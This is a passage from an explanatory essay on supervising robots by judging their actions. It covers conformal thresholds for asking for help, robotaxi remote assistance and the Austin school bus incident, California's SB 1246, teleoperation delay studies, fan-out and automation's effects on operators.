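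This rule needs an accurate value for p, and a program's own confidence may not be accurate. A program that reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time will ask too rarely.

### Setting the threshold from past orders

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold from a program's past results, so nobody has to assume that the program's confidence is accurate. KnowNo uses it to decide when a robot should ask for help. The warehouse could apply conformal prediction to its mugs.

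The company first runs the program on n past orders for which it knows the right item, and notes how much confidence the program gave that item each time. It also chooses ε, the share of orders for which it will tolerate the robot leaving the right item out of consideration. It then sorts the confidences from highest to lowest and uses as its cut-off the one in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

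For each new order, the robot lists every item whose confidence reaches the cut-off. If the list has exactly one item, the robot packs it. If the list has several items or none, the robot asks.

Suppose the company uses 19 past orders, and the four lowest confidences in the right item were 0.35, 0.28, 0.21 and 0.12. With ε at 20%, k is 16, so the cut-off is 0.35. With ε at 10%, k is 18 and the cut-off falls to 0.21.

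| Confidence in the blue, navy and green mugs | Cut-off of 0.35 | Cut-off of 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58, 0.37, 0.05 | Asks: blue or navy? | Asks: blue or navy? |
| 0.70, 0.24, 0.06 | Packs blue | Asks: blue or navy? |
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | Packs blue | Packs blue |

The method guarantees that the right item will be on the list at least 80% of the time with the first cut-off and 90% with the second. If the new order is of the same kind as the 19 old ones, the program's confidence in the right item is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, and 16 of those places put it at or above the first cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the program is poor, but a poor program produces longer lists, so the robot asks more often.

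If the supervisor always picks the right item when it is on the list, the robot will also pack the right item at least 80% or 90% of the time. A warehouse would want a higher rate, but a 99% guarantee requires at least 99 past orders. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the ranking.

The guarantee is an average over many orders, so the robot may do much worse on one kind of product and better on the rest. It also stops holding when the stock changes, since the program may make mistakes on new products that it didn't make on the old orders. Finally, it covers only one choice at a time. If an order has five items, each with an 80% chance of being on its list, and the mistakes are independent, all five will be on their lists only 33% of the time. The company can avoid this by calibrating on whole orders, using the lowest confidence the program gave to any right item in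 each order.

### Learning from the answers

A robot that asks for help can also learn from the answers. In DAgger, a well-known training method, the robot follows its current policy, a person supplies the right action for the situations it gets into, and the program retrains the policy on all the examples collected so far. ThriftyDAgger and Fleet-DAgger are variants. All three rely on demonstrations rather than judgments of right or wrong.

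A robot that learns this way may need to ask for help because a situation is unfamiliar, such as a box in a colour it has never seen, or because it is familiar but risky, such as a wine glass at the edge of a bin. One way to detect unfamiliar situations is to train several copies of the policy on different parts of the data and check whether they choose different actions. This test would miss the wine glass if all the copies had learned the same clumsy grip, so the robot also needs to estimate how likely it is to succeed. If the supervisor can help with only 1% of actions, the program can set the thresholds for disagreement and likelihood of success so that the robot asks about 1% of the time.

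When several robots ask at once, somebody has to decide which to answer first, and the least certain robot is not always the most urgent. Suppose one robot is waiting because it is unsure about a mug, which costs $1 a minute, and another has stopped with its arm across a conveyor belt, which costs $20 a minute. Each question takes a minute to answer. Answering the robot at the belt first costs $22 in total, while answering the other one first costs $41.

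The robot's threshold can also change as answers come in. Let w be the width of the list, so that the robot lists every item with a confidence of at least 1 − w. After each answer, the program sets

new w = w + η × (miss − ε),

where η is a step size and "miss" is 1 if the right item was not on the list and 0 if it was. With ε at 0.1 and η at 0.05, a miss widens the list by 0.045 and a success narrows it by 0.005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the share of misses settles near one in ten even if the stock gradually changes.

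This update assumes that the supervisor answers after every order. Researchers in 2025 studied conformal methods for intermittent feedback, where people answer only sometimes. One correction is to divide each step by the probability of getting an answer. If the supervisor answers one order in five at random, each step becomes five times as large, so w moves as fast on average as it would with an answer to every order.

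But the correction fails if the robot gets answers only for the orders it asked about. The probability of an answer is then zero for every order on which it was confident, and no step size can make up for that. The program also has to send the supervisor a few confident decisions, chosen at random.

### Confident mistakes

A robot does not ask for help when it is confidently wrong. If a label has faded and the program gives the wrong mug a confidence of 0.97, the robot packs it, and the supervisor never sees the order. Suppose the robot asks about 100 of 1,000 orders and gets nine of the other 900 wrong. Even a perfect supervisor cannot correct those nine. Random checks on 5% of the orders the robot didn't ask about would find one such error about every 2,200 orders.

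Conformal prediction limits how often, on average, the robot is confident but wrong, but it cannot identify which confident decisions are wrong. Whatever makes a program misread a label may also make it confident in the misreading. A separate check that uses different evidence, such as scales under the box, is more likely to catch the error. Designers can make the problem worse by penalising the robot during training for each question it asks, which rewards it for overstating its confidence.

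### How robotaxis ask for help

Companies that run driverless vehicles already rely on the vehicles to ask for help. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven of these companies with questions about their remote workers, and they replied that month and the next. Aurora's reply, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), describes how its driverless trucks ask for help. A truck that meets something unusual, such as an odd road closure, asks a specialist for information or advice. It keeps driving itself and acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody replies, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

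The other companies describe similar systems but differ in what the remote worker may do. The delays in the table are one-way message times. Some come from the letters and others from later correspondence reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, in which Senator Edward J. Markey's office sums up his inquiry.

| Company | What the remote worker may do | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | None given |
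| May Mobility | Suggest a manoeuvre or approve one the vehicle proposes | Usually 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | 300 milliseconds from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the vehicle, and drive it as a last resort | None given |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Median of 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
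| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 milliseconds at worst |

This work is only partly supervision by evaluation. May Mobility's agents approve plans, but Waymo's may answer questions about what is on the road. Motional comes closer to treating its agents' answers as judgments of right or wrong, because it says the plans they have reviewed can become training data.

Tesla goes furthest towards direct control. According to its letter, operators may take over only when everything else has failed and the car is moving at no more than 2 mph. They can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla also writes that direct input starts only from a standstill, which is stricter than the 2 mph limit. Tesla says it allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

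Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but it has built a tool for one rare case, when a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt the car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### Seventy people and three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest staffing figures. As of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides a week. About half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The agents do not watch particular cars. When a car requests help, the system assigns the request to a free agent with the right training, who typically spends only seconds on it before becoming available again.

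That is about 43 vehicles per agent, although some vehicles will have been parked or charging. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 106 seconds per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. Help can therefore take up only a small part of the average ride.

By October 2026, according to Infobae, Waymo's fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 vehicles, about 1,200 of them in the San Francisco Bay Area. With February's 70 agents, the whole fleet would average about 57 vehicles per agent. But the number of agents may have changed since then, and Waymo expects its staffing to change as its cars ask for help less often per mile.

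The cars seem to ask early. Waymo says in its letter that a car may ask even when it could confidently proceed, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. Asking early reduces the risk of asking too late, but it also means that agents start work on many questions that no longer matter by the time the agents can answer.

An agent who receives a request has not followed the drive so far and must build situation awareness within seconds. The earlier evidence on long watches applies only partly, because these agents respond to requests rather than watch an uneventful scene for rare events. Their shifts are still long. Aurora's specialists work 12 hours at a time, while May Mobility's agents work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

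### Whether a quarter of a second matters

Markey's office criticises Waymo for using workers abroad, because messages to and from them take two-thirds longer. Waymo replies that the route through the network matters more than distance, and that its American centres have the same delay although they are over 1,000 miles apart. Whatever the cause, the overseas delay is only a tenth of a second longer, while the whole exchange, including the agent's thinking time, takes what Waymo calls "a matter of seconds".

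A car at 25 mph covers about 11 metres a second. It travels about one metre during an extra tenth of a second of delay, but 56 metres while an agent takes five seconds to answer. For a moving car, the agent's thinking time therefore matters much more than which country the agent is in. If the car has stopped, neither delay brings it closer to an obstacle, although the traffic around it can still change.

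Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. The limit for driving doesn't automatically apply to assistance, because a remote driver has to correct the steering continuously, while a car that only receives advice can brake for a cyclist by itself.

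The companies point out that a vehicle that loses its connection finds a safe place to stop. Markey's office takes this as a sign that the vehicles depend on people. A robot that asks for help should also stop this way, but stopping may not be safe. A packing robot can hold still with little harm, but a car that waits in a traffic lane may block an ambulance. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, told developers in July 2026 that driverless vehicles showed a clear pattern of interfering with first responders.

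### What the companies did not disclose

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its vehicles ask for help. Waymo and May Mobility called the figures confidential business information, and Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. Waymo also argued that the raw number would reveal little about its cars, since most requests resolve on their own. That is a good reason to publish both the number of requests and the number that an agent answered, but Waymo gave neither.

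Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell how much the vehicles depend on people. They also can't judge whether the thresholds are sensible, because that would require at least the share of requests that turned out to be necessary and the share of mistakes that the vehicle made without asking. For example, Motional reported in its letter that unusual fixed obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting round obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of requests fell, stayed the same or rose.

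The companies also withheld much of the information needed to judge how well the advice works. Markey asked for every crash, near-miss or disengagement in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had no such crashes or near-misses. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, and Tesla did not address the question in its reply. Waymo withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles as well, though its public figures allow a rough estimate.

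### The school bus in Austin

Waymo sent its letter five weeks after one of its cars asked for help and received a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, on 3 March 2026.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The road has two through-lanes in each direction, with nothing dividing the two directions. The weather was clear, the road was dry and the light was good.

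An empty Waymo car heading east in the left through-lane was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the right eastbound lane before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed, and nobody crashed.

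These facts rest largely on video. The NTSB has not determined why the agent said "No", and nothing published favours one explanation over the others. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the picture, misunderstood the question or pressed the wrong button. The passing vehicles may have briefly hidden the bus, or made the agent think that traffic could go.

Markey's office asks whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an old picture. The agent was in Michigan, which makes a missing licence or an old picture less likely. Waymo's agents without American licences work in the Philippines, and the median delay for its American centres is 150 milliseconds. The car had already stopped for the bus before it asked, so even a picture a few seconds old should have shown the signals. An unusually long delay remains possible.

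CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that the investigation could last 12 to 14 months, which would put its conclusions in early 2027. By the time of that report, Waymo had received at least two dozen violations in Austin for its cars passing school buses. Waymo said that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, that none of the events had involved a collision, and that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers.

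In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles over software that could let them pass stopped school buses, and said it had finished updating them on 17 November. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after that update. According to Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026), the inquiry is about how effective the recall was. It is not a finding that the update failed, and Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March.

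A robot that decides when to ask can fail in two ways, which need different remedies. A car that passes a bus without asking is confidently wrong, and better software or a lower threshold for asking might help. The car on East Oltorf Street correctly stopped and asked, but its mistake came from the answer it received and how it acted on that answer.

### What the question left out

The agent had to judge two facts with one answer: whether the vehicle was a school bus, and whether its signals were active. Because "No" is correct if either is false, the answer didn't show whether the agent had mistaken the bus for another vehicle or missed the lights. Two separate questions would have shown which, and a program that had just stopped for a bus might have flagged a "No" to the first as a likely mistake.

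The question also didn't ask whether the car should pass. An agent who knew that the answer would send the car past a bus loading children might have looked again. The drawback of asking about the action is that the agent has to know the traffic law of the state the car is in, as well as see the lights. With a question of fact, the car applies the law itself, but a single wrong fact is then enough to make an illegal action look legal.

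The NTSB doesn't quote a third answer, such as "cannot tell", though the agent's screen may have offered one. The question also didn't reflect that a wrong "No", which sent the car past children, was a worse mistake than a wrong "Yes", which would have kept an empty car waiting until the bus left.

The car could have allowed for this by treating the answer as evidence. Suppose it had estimated a 70% chance that the signals were active, and that agents answer "No" for 2% of buses with active signals and 98% of those without. After one "No", the chance of active signals would still be 4.5%. If the company allowed a car to pass only when that chance was below 1%, the car would have stayed where it was and asked another agent. A second "No" would lower the chance to about 0.1%, as long as the same poor picture hadn't misled the second agent too.

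### Whether a vehicle can reject bad advice

According to Markey's office, every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo wrote that its system is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions and that it checks this with every software release. The report argues that the Austin event casts doubt on these assurances.

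The claim is plausible for advice that the car can check against something its sensors detect clearly, because the car then doesn't need to rely on the agent. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is about to enter it, the car's own sensors can detect the cyclist. Waymo points to a video in which a car delays a suggested route for this reason.

The car in Austin had no such check. It requested help because it was uncertain about the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer about them. The lane ahead may also have been clear, in which case a collision test would have found no problem. A vehicle can use the information it has to reject conflicting advice, but it requests help mainly when that information is insufficient.

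So Markey's criticism holds against the broad claim that vehicles will refuse unsafe advice, but one event doesn't show how often they accept it. Measuring that would require counting the wrong answers vehicles receive and how many they reject. A company could do this in simulation, without putting anyone at risk, by sending its software recorded scenes with deliberately wrong answers. A 2025 audit of Waymo's programme by TÜV SÜD, a certification company, is only indirect evidence. The auditors examined training and daily operations and confirmed that the agents' work met the industry's definition of remote assistance.

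### California's line between driving and advising

California has since written the difference between remote driving and remote assistance into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and its requirements take effect on 1 July 2028. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), defines a remote driver as someone outside the driver's seat who brakes, steers, accelerates or shifts gear in real time, taking over part or all of the driving when the automated system falls back. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip, alerts it that it needs to reach a safe state, or gives it new goals, but doesn't drive.

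Only remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a driving licence valid in California for that class of vehicle. An earlier version would have covered assistants too, according to an analysis by the California Legislature and a statement by the Office of Senator Cortese, who wrote the bill.

| | Earlier version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Remote drivers | In the US, with a California licence | In the US, with a licence valid in California |
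| Remote assistants | In the US, with a California licence | No rule on location or licence |
| Staffing | At least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles | Enough to respond immediately to every request |

The fixed ratio would have required Waymo to have 400 people on duty if all of its roughly 1,200 Bay Area cars were in service at once. In February, it had about 70 on duty for its whole fleet. The final rule lets the company choose the number, as long as remote workers can respond immediately to requests for support, except during phone network failures outside the company's control.

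The law's opening findings still state that people who provide remote input must be in the United States, to avoid longer delays. But the section that sets the requirement mentions only remote drivers. Waymo's agents in the Philippines could therefore keep advising cars in California. A Tesla operator who steers a car at 10 mph would probably count as a remote driver. The agent in Novi would have been an assistant, so the licence rule would not have applied even if the bus had stopped in California.

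Much of the law concerns stuck vehicles. Companies must immediately send a technician when a vehicle blocks traffic or an emergency official asks for one. A city or county can sue for up to $10,000 per vehicle if a car interferes with emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official's request. This gives companies a reason to care about where a car waits for an answer as well as whether it asks.

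Companies must also report to the state every quarter on crashes, blocked roads and how quickly their technicians arrived, and the state will publish summaries for each company. The required records do not include how often the vehicles ask remote assistants for help.

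## How judging compares with direct control and full autonomy

Controlling a robot directly or letting it act on its own might work better than judging its actions. The three modes have different requirements and tend to fail in different ways.

| | Direct control | Supervision by evaluation | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person supplies | Movements or commands | Verdicts of right or wrong | Nothing during operation |
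| Attention needed | Constant while the machine moves | Enough to see each action that needs a verdict | None during operation |
| Skill needed | Doing the task through the controls | Recognising a right action | None for the user, a lot for the engineers beforehand |
| Tolerance of delay | Low, since every correction has to wait | High for teaching, low for stopping an action | Complete |
| Machines per person | Usually one | One if the person judges every action, more if the machine can work alone for a while | No limit |
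| Typical failure | Slow, tiring work and slips of the hand | A missed error or a needless objection | An error that nobody stops |

### Controlling a robot through a delay

Direct control becomes much harder when the operator sees the result of each movement late. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began to measure this effect in the early 1960s. Sheridan and Ferrell, in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed people on a simple task and concluded that measurements made without a delay can sometimes predict how long the task will take with a delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopt, without prompting, a strategy he called "move-and-wait". They make a movement, stop until they can see its result, and then make the next.

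This makes the effect of a delay fairly easy to estimate:

time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

Suppose an operator steering the packing robot by hand needs five seconds to pack a mug, plus time to check the gripper's position ten times. Each check takes 3.7 seconds (a 3.5-second delay and a 0.2-second reaction time), so packing the mug takes 5 + 10 × 3.7 = 42 seconds in total.

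Ferrell's manipulator could move in only two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that could also lift, tilt and turn objects. He created a delay of 3.5 seconds by running one videotape through two recorders, the first recording the picture and the second playing it back. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and lowered a plate with a hole over a peg. They all moved and waited, though nobody had taught them to. With the delay, the tasks took about ten times as long, and the time increased linearly with the number of waits. The delay affected precise positioning most, because it required many small movements with a wait after each.

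A person who only judges the arm also avoids two problems that operators had with direct control. Operators had to hold the controls still for 3.5 seconds at a time while they waited, and even breathing could move the controls. They also couldn't feel what the arm was touching, so they sometimes pressed the gripper into the table and wasted several moves before they noticed.

An operator can also hand parts of a task to the machine. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1967) had people use a pair of simulated fingers to lift a block and put it into a hole. Three operators took between 72 and 91 seconds on average without a delay, and between 230 and 287 seconds with a delay of 12.8 seconds. Two of them then tried automatic routines for lifting the block, finding the hole, and lowering and releasing the block. With the delay, the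 routines cut the number of commands by about a third, and both operators found the task much easier. But the routines didn't reliably save time. One operator was slower with them under the delay, and without a delay both took about 50% longer than by hand.

*Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, a preliminary evaluation of another system, reports the opposite result for time. Users finished sooner when they shared control with a computer, and they preferred this to manual control. The time saved probably depends on how good the automatic routines are. In both experiments people still told the machine what to do next, so neither shows how well judging would have worked.

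McCandlish also tested operators who saw the scene only intermittently. Intermittent viewing made the average time longer in all nine combinations of delay and inertia that he tried, by 18% to 44%, although he wrote in his abstract that it did not seem to impair performance. This matters for judging too, because a supervisor depends on the viewing channel as much as an operator does.

A long delay doesn't rule out direct control. In 1999, operators on the ground controlled an arm on a satellite with a round-trip delay of about seven seconds, as Imaida, Yokokohji and colleagues (2004) describe in *Ground–Space Bilateral Teleoperation of ETS-VII Robot Arm by Direct Bilateral Coupling*. The system remained stable even though it sent forces back to the operator's hand, and the operators used it to trace a slope and put a peg into a hole. Engineers have also built predictive displays, which show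 where the machine should be before the real picture arrives. Sheridan (1993) reviews 30 years of such work in *Space teleoperation through time delay*.

Moving and then waiting works only if the surroundings don't change in the meantime. A surgeon who has to stop a bleed, for example, can't pause after every movement. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study relevant to remote surgery, people guided an arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. In early trials they began to pause between movements, so the researchers imposed a time limit and a pace to prevent it.

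Judging avoids these drawbacks only if the robot carries on without waiting for the verdict. A robot that takes ten steps and waits 3.5 seconds for approval after each one loses 35 seconds, about as much as an operator who moves and waits. If it carries on, the verdict on one step arrives during a later one, which is soon enough to teach the robot but too late to prevent a bad step. Judging whole attempts instead would reduce the waiting but give the robot less information.

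### A comparison that researchers have rarely made

Few experiments, if any, have had people both control a robot and judge it on the same task. Neither the arm task nor OpenAI's backflip experiment included direct control. Most of the evidence for the second premise, that judging demands less than controlling, is therefore indirect.

The arm task allows a rough comparison. A person who can reliably press four keys can take the shortest route to the target from the first move. The arm supervised by right-or-wrong judgments took about twice as many moves as necessary even after learning, and it had to learn each new target from the beginning. For anyone who can use a keyboard or joystick, direct control is clearly better for this task.

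Judging and direct control perform more similarly for someone who depends on brain signals. Suppose a cursor moves along a row, and a program reads the user's "left" and "right" correctly with probability q. The cursor gets 2q − 1 steps closer to the target per move on average, so it needs 1 / (2q − 1) times as many moves as the shortest route. If q is 75%, it needs twice as many, the same as the judged arm. Direct control would be the better choice if the program read directions more accurately than this, and the user wouldn't have to teach the program where the target was.

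But the panel has four directions, which are harder to tell apart than two, and a user must produce each command deliberately, whereas an error-related potential occurs without effort. To settle the question, researchers would have to test both methods on the same people with the same electrodes. They would also have to include the time spent on calibration and learning, which could easily outweigh a small difference in the number of moves.

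### How many robots one person can serve

Even if judging were no easier than controlling, it could still be worthwhile if it let one person look after more robots. Researchers call the number of robots one person can operate at once the fan-out. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive it from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to bring it back up.

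fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help, its fan-out, the number of such robots one person can supervise, is 60 / 10 + 1 = 7. After helping the first robot, the person has time to help six others before the first needs help again. A robot that needs continuous steering can work alone for almost no time, so its fan-out is about one. At Waymo's ratio of about 43 vehicles per agent, each car would have to operate without help for at least 42 times as long as it occupies an agent.

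One person can serve seven robots only if they ask for help in perfect rotation. In practice two may ask at once, and one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot waits ten seconds on average before the person attends to it, the fan-out drops from 7 to 4.

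Waiting time depends on the number of robots. In the next table, both times vary at random with the same averages of 60 and 10 seconds, so one robot may need help after five seconds and another after three minutes. The table uses a standard queueing model in which one person helps one robot at a time.

| Robots | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for help | Robots working at any moment |
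|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 5 seconds | 3.2 |
| 5 | 64% | 8 seconds | 3.8 |
| 6 | 74% | 12 seconds | 4.4 |
| 7 | 81% | 16 seconds | 4.9 |

With perfect timing, six of the seven robots would be working at any moment, but with random timing only about five are. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, one person should serve five of these robots rather than seven.

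In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, one operator supervised four military drones. Most of the waiting arose because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention, rather than from queues. Counting all the waiting lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and by 36% even in a highly automated version that used management by exception, in which the machine goes ahead unless the operator objects. That version most resembles supervision by evaluation, and the result suggests that reducing the input people have to give doesn't solve the problem of noticing when it is needed.

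Giving a verdict instead of a command also shortens only part of the interaction, so the advantage shrinks if the person first needs time to understand what the robot is doing. Suppose a command takes five seconds, a verdict takes one, and the neglect time is 60 seconds. The fan-out would be 13 for commands and 61 for verdicts. If understanding the situation takes another five seconds, the fan-out falls to 7 for commands and 11 for verdicts.

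The advantage can disappear if a verdict helps the robot less than a command would. A robot told only "wrong" has to find a better action by itself, and it may soon need help again. If its neglect time falls from 60 seconds to 30, the fan-out for verdicts is 30 / 6 + 1 = 6, lower than for commands.

Both times in the formula are hard to measure. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot driving into a dead end may seem effective because it is rapidly approaching its target, which makes its neglect time look longer than it should. An engineer can also lengthen the neglect time by slowing the robot down, which gets no more work done. Interaction time consists largely of thinking, which nobody can observe. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure the fan-out and how long the robots stay active, then use the equation to calculate the effort of interacting with them.

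### What people lose when they stop controlling

A person who has left control to a machine may find it hard to take over again. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argues that manual skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored a plant for years may no longer be skilled at running it by hand. Operators also retain their knowledge of a process by applying that knowledge and seeing the results. Yet they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

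Her paper also notes that the people who monitored early automated plants had once run such plants by hand, which later generations would not have done. Lacking that experience could affect a supervisor's verdicts as well as their ability to take over. A supervisor who used to pack boxes knows how a loose mug feels and which handles tend to snap, but their successor may never have packed a box. A paralysed user who could never steer the arm has no such skill to lose, so this problem mainly affects workplaces.

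People also lose track of the current situation. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from a computer program. Some versions acted only with the person's consent, and others acted unless the person objected. After the program failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide for themselves. They had generally perceived the facts but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris think this was most likely because people had stopped actively working through the information. The problem was greater under full automation than at the intermediate levels, which suggests that it is better to have people judge a system's actions than to leave them with no part in its decisions.

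Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As automation increased, routine performance improved and, less clearly, workload fell. But people had poorer situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to selecting actions. A robot supervised by evaluation is past that point, because it selects all its own actions.

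How serious this is depends on what happens after the supervisor says "wrong". If the robot can stop safely and try something else, the supervisor never has to take over, so slow manual decisions do little harm. If the supervisor must also take control in an emergency, they may have only seconds to do a job they no longer practise. Poor situation awareness matters in both cases, because the supervisor has to understand the situation to judge the robot's actions.

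### When a fallible judge is better than none

Full autonomy needs no supervisor, so one is worth having only if they prevent more harm than they cause. If b is again the base rate of errors, h the share caught and f the share of good actions rejected, a supervisor who can stop the robot is worthwhile if, per action,

b × h × cost of an error > (1 − b) × f × cost of a needless stop + cost of judging.

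The reliable warehouse robot's supervisor stops nine errors and about 50 good actions in every 1,000 actions. As before, if judging takes no effort, it is worthwhile only when an error does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a needless stop.

Judging costs money when the supervisor is an employee. Suppose an error costs $20, a needless stop costs $1, and the supervisor earns $30 an hour and spends ten seconds on each action. Over 1,000 actions, the supervisor prevents $180 of damage, causes about $50 of needless stops and earns about $83, which leaves the company about $47 better off. If the robot improves until it gets 0.5% of its actions wrong, the supervisor prevents $90 of damage and the company loses about $43. The company would then do better to let the robot work alone, unless an error costs about $30 or more.

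This assumes that stopping an error prevents all of its damage. If stopping the arm still leaves a mug half out of its box, the supervisor has prevented only part of the damage, so errors must be even more damaging to justify supervision.

Teaching the robot can also make the supervisor less useful as a guard against its errors. Suppose the robot makes ten errors in 1,000 actions, each of a different kind, and the supervisor always recognises nine of them and never the tenth. If the robot learns from the verdicts to avoid those nine, the only error left is the one the supervisor judges right. The supervisor then prevents no errors but still objects to about 50 good actions. To find the remaining error, the company needs other evidence, such as customers' complaints or the verdicts of a second supervisor with different experience.

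### When "go ahead" overrides a cautious machine

The calculation changes if the machine stops by itself and the supervisor can tell it to continue, as the Waymo agent in effect did at the school bus in Austin.

Suppose a delivery robot stops 1,000 times because it isn't sure it can safely cross a street. In 100 of these cases, crossing would be dangerous. A supervisor says "go ahead" in 95% of the safe cases and 10% of the dangerous ones. That saves the robot 855 needless waits but sends it into ten dangerous crossings. If a needless wait costs $1, the supervisor is worth having only if a dangerous crossing costs less than $85.50 on average, before counting wages.

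As errors become more expensive, a supervisor who can stop a machine becomes more valuable and one who can start it becomes less valuable. A company could therefore let any one person stop the robot but require two people to release it. If their mistakes were independent, two supervisors would both approve only one of the 100 dangerous crossings and about 812 of the 900 safe ones. Before wages, they would be worth having if a dangerous crossing cost less than about $812. The benefit would be much smaller if both supervisors looked at the same poor picture.

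Waiting can also be dangerous, for instance if the robot has stopped on a railway crossing. In that case, a wrong "stay there" could be worse than a wrong "go ahead", and requiring two approvals would take too long.

### Who takes the blame

A company may also want a supervisor so that somebody is responsible when the robot makes a mistake. Madeleine Clare Elish warns against this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, even if they had little control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it at the operator's expense. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

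Supervision by evaluation fits this description well. If the reliable warehouse robot carries out 100,000 actions, a supervisor who catches 90% of its errors will miss about 100. The company can predict this number, but nobody can predict which errors will be missed. If a miss leads to an accident, it will look like the supervisor's own carelessness, especially on a replay that shows investigators exactly where to look.

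One reply to Elish is that some supervisors have control and fail to use it. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver could have braked, but she had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. She seems to bear some responsibility. But the National Transportation Safety Board also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency, which supports part of Elish's argument.

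Another reply is that responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided. Courts and investigators can hold a supervisor responsible for looking away and also hold the company responsible for asking one person to watch for hours. This is right in principle, but people may not judge that way. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary accidents in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one had made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

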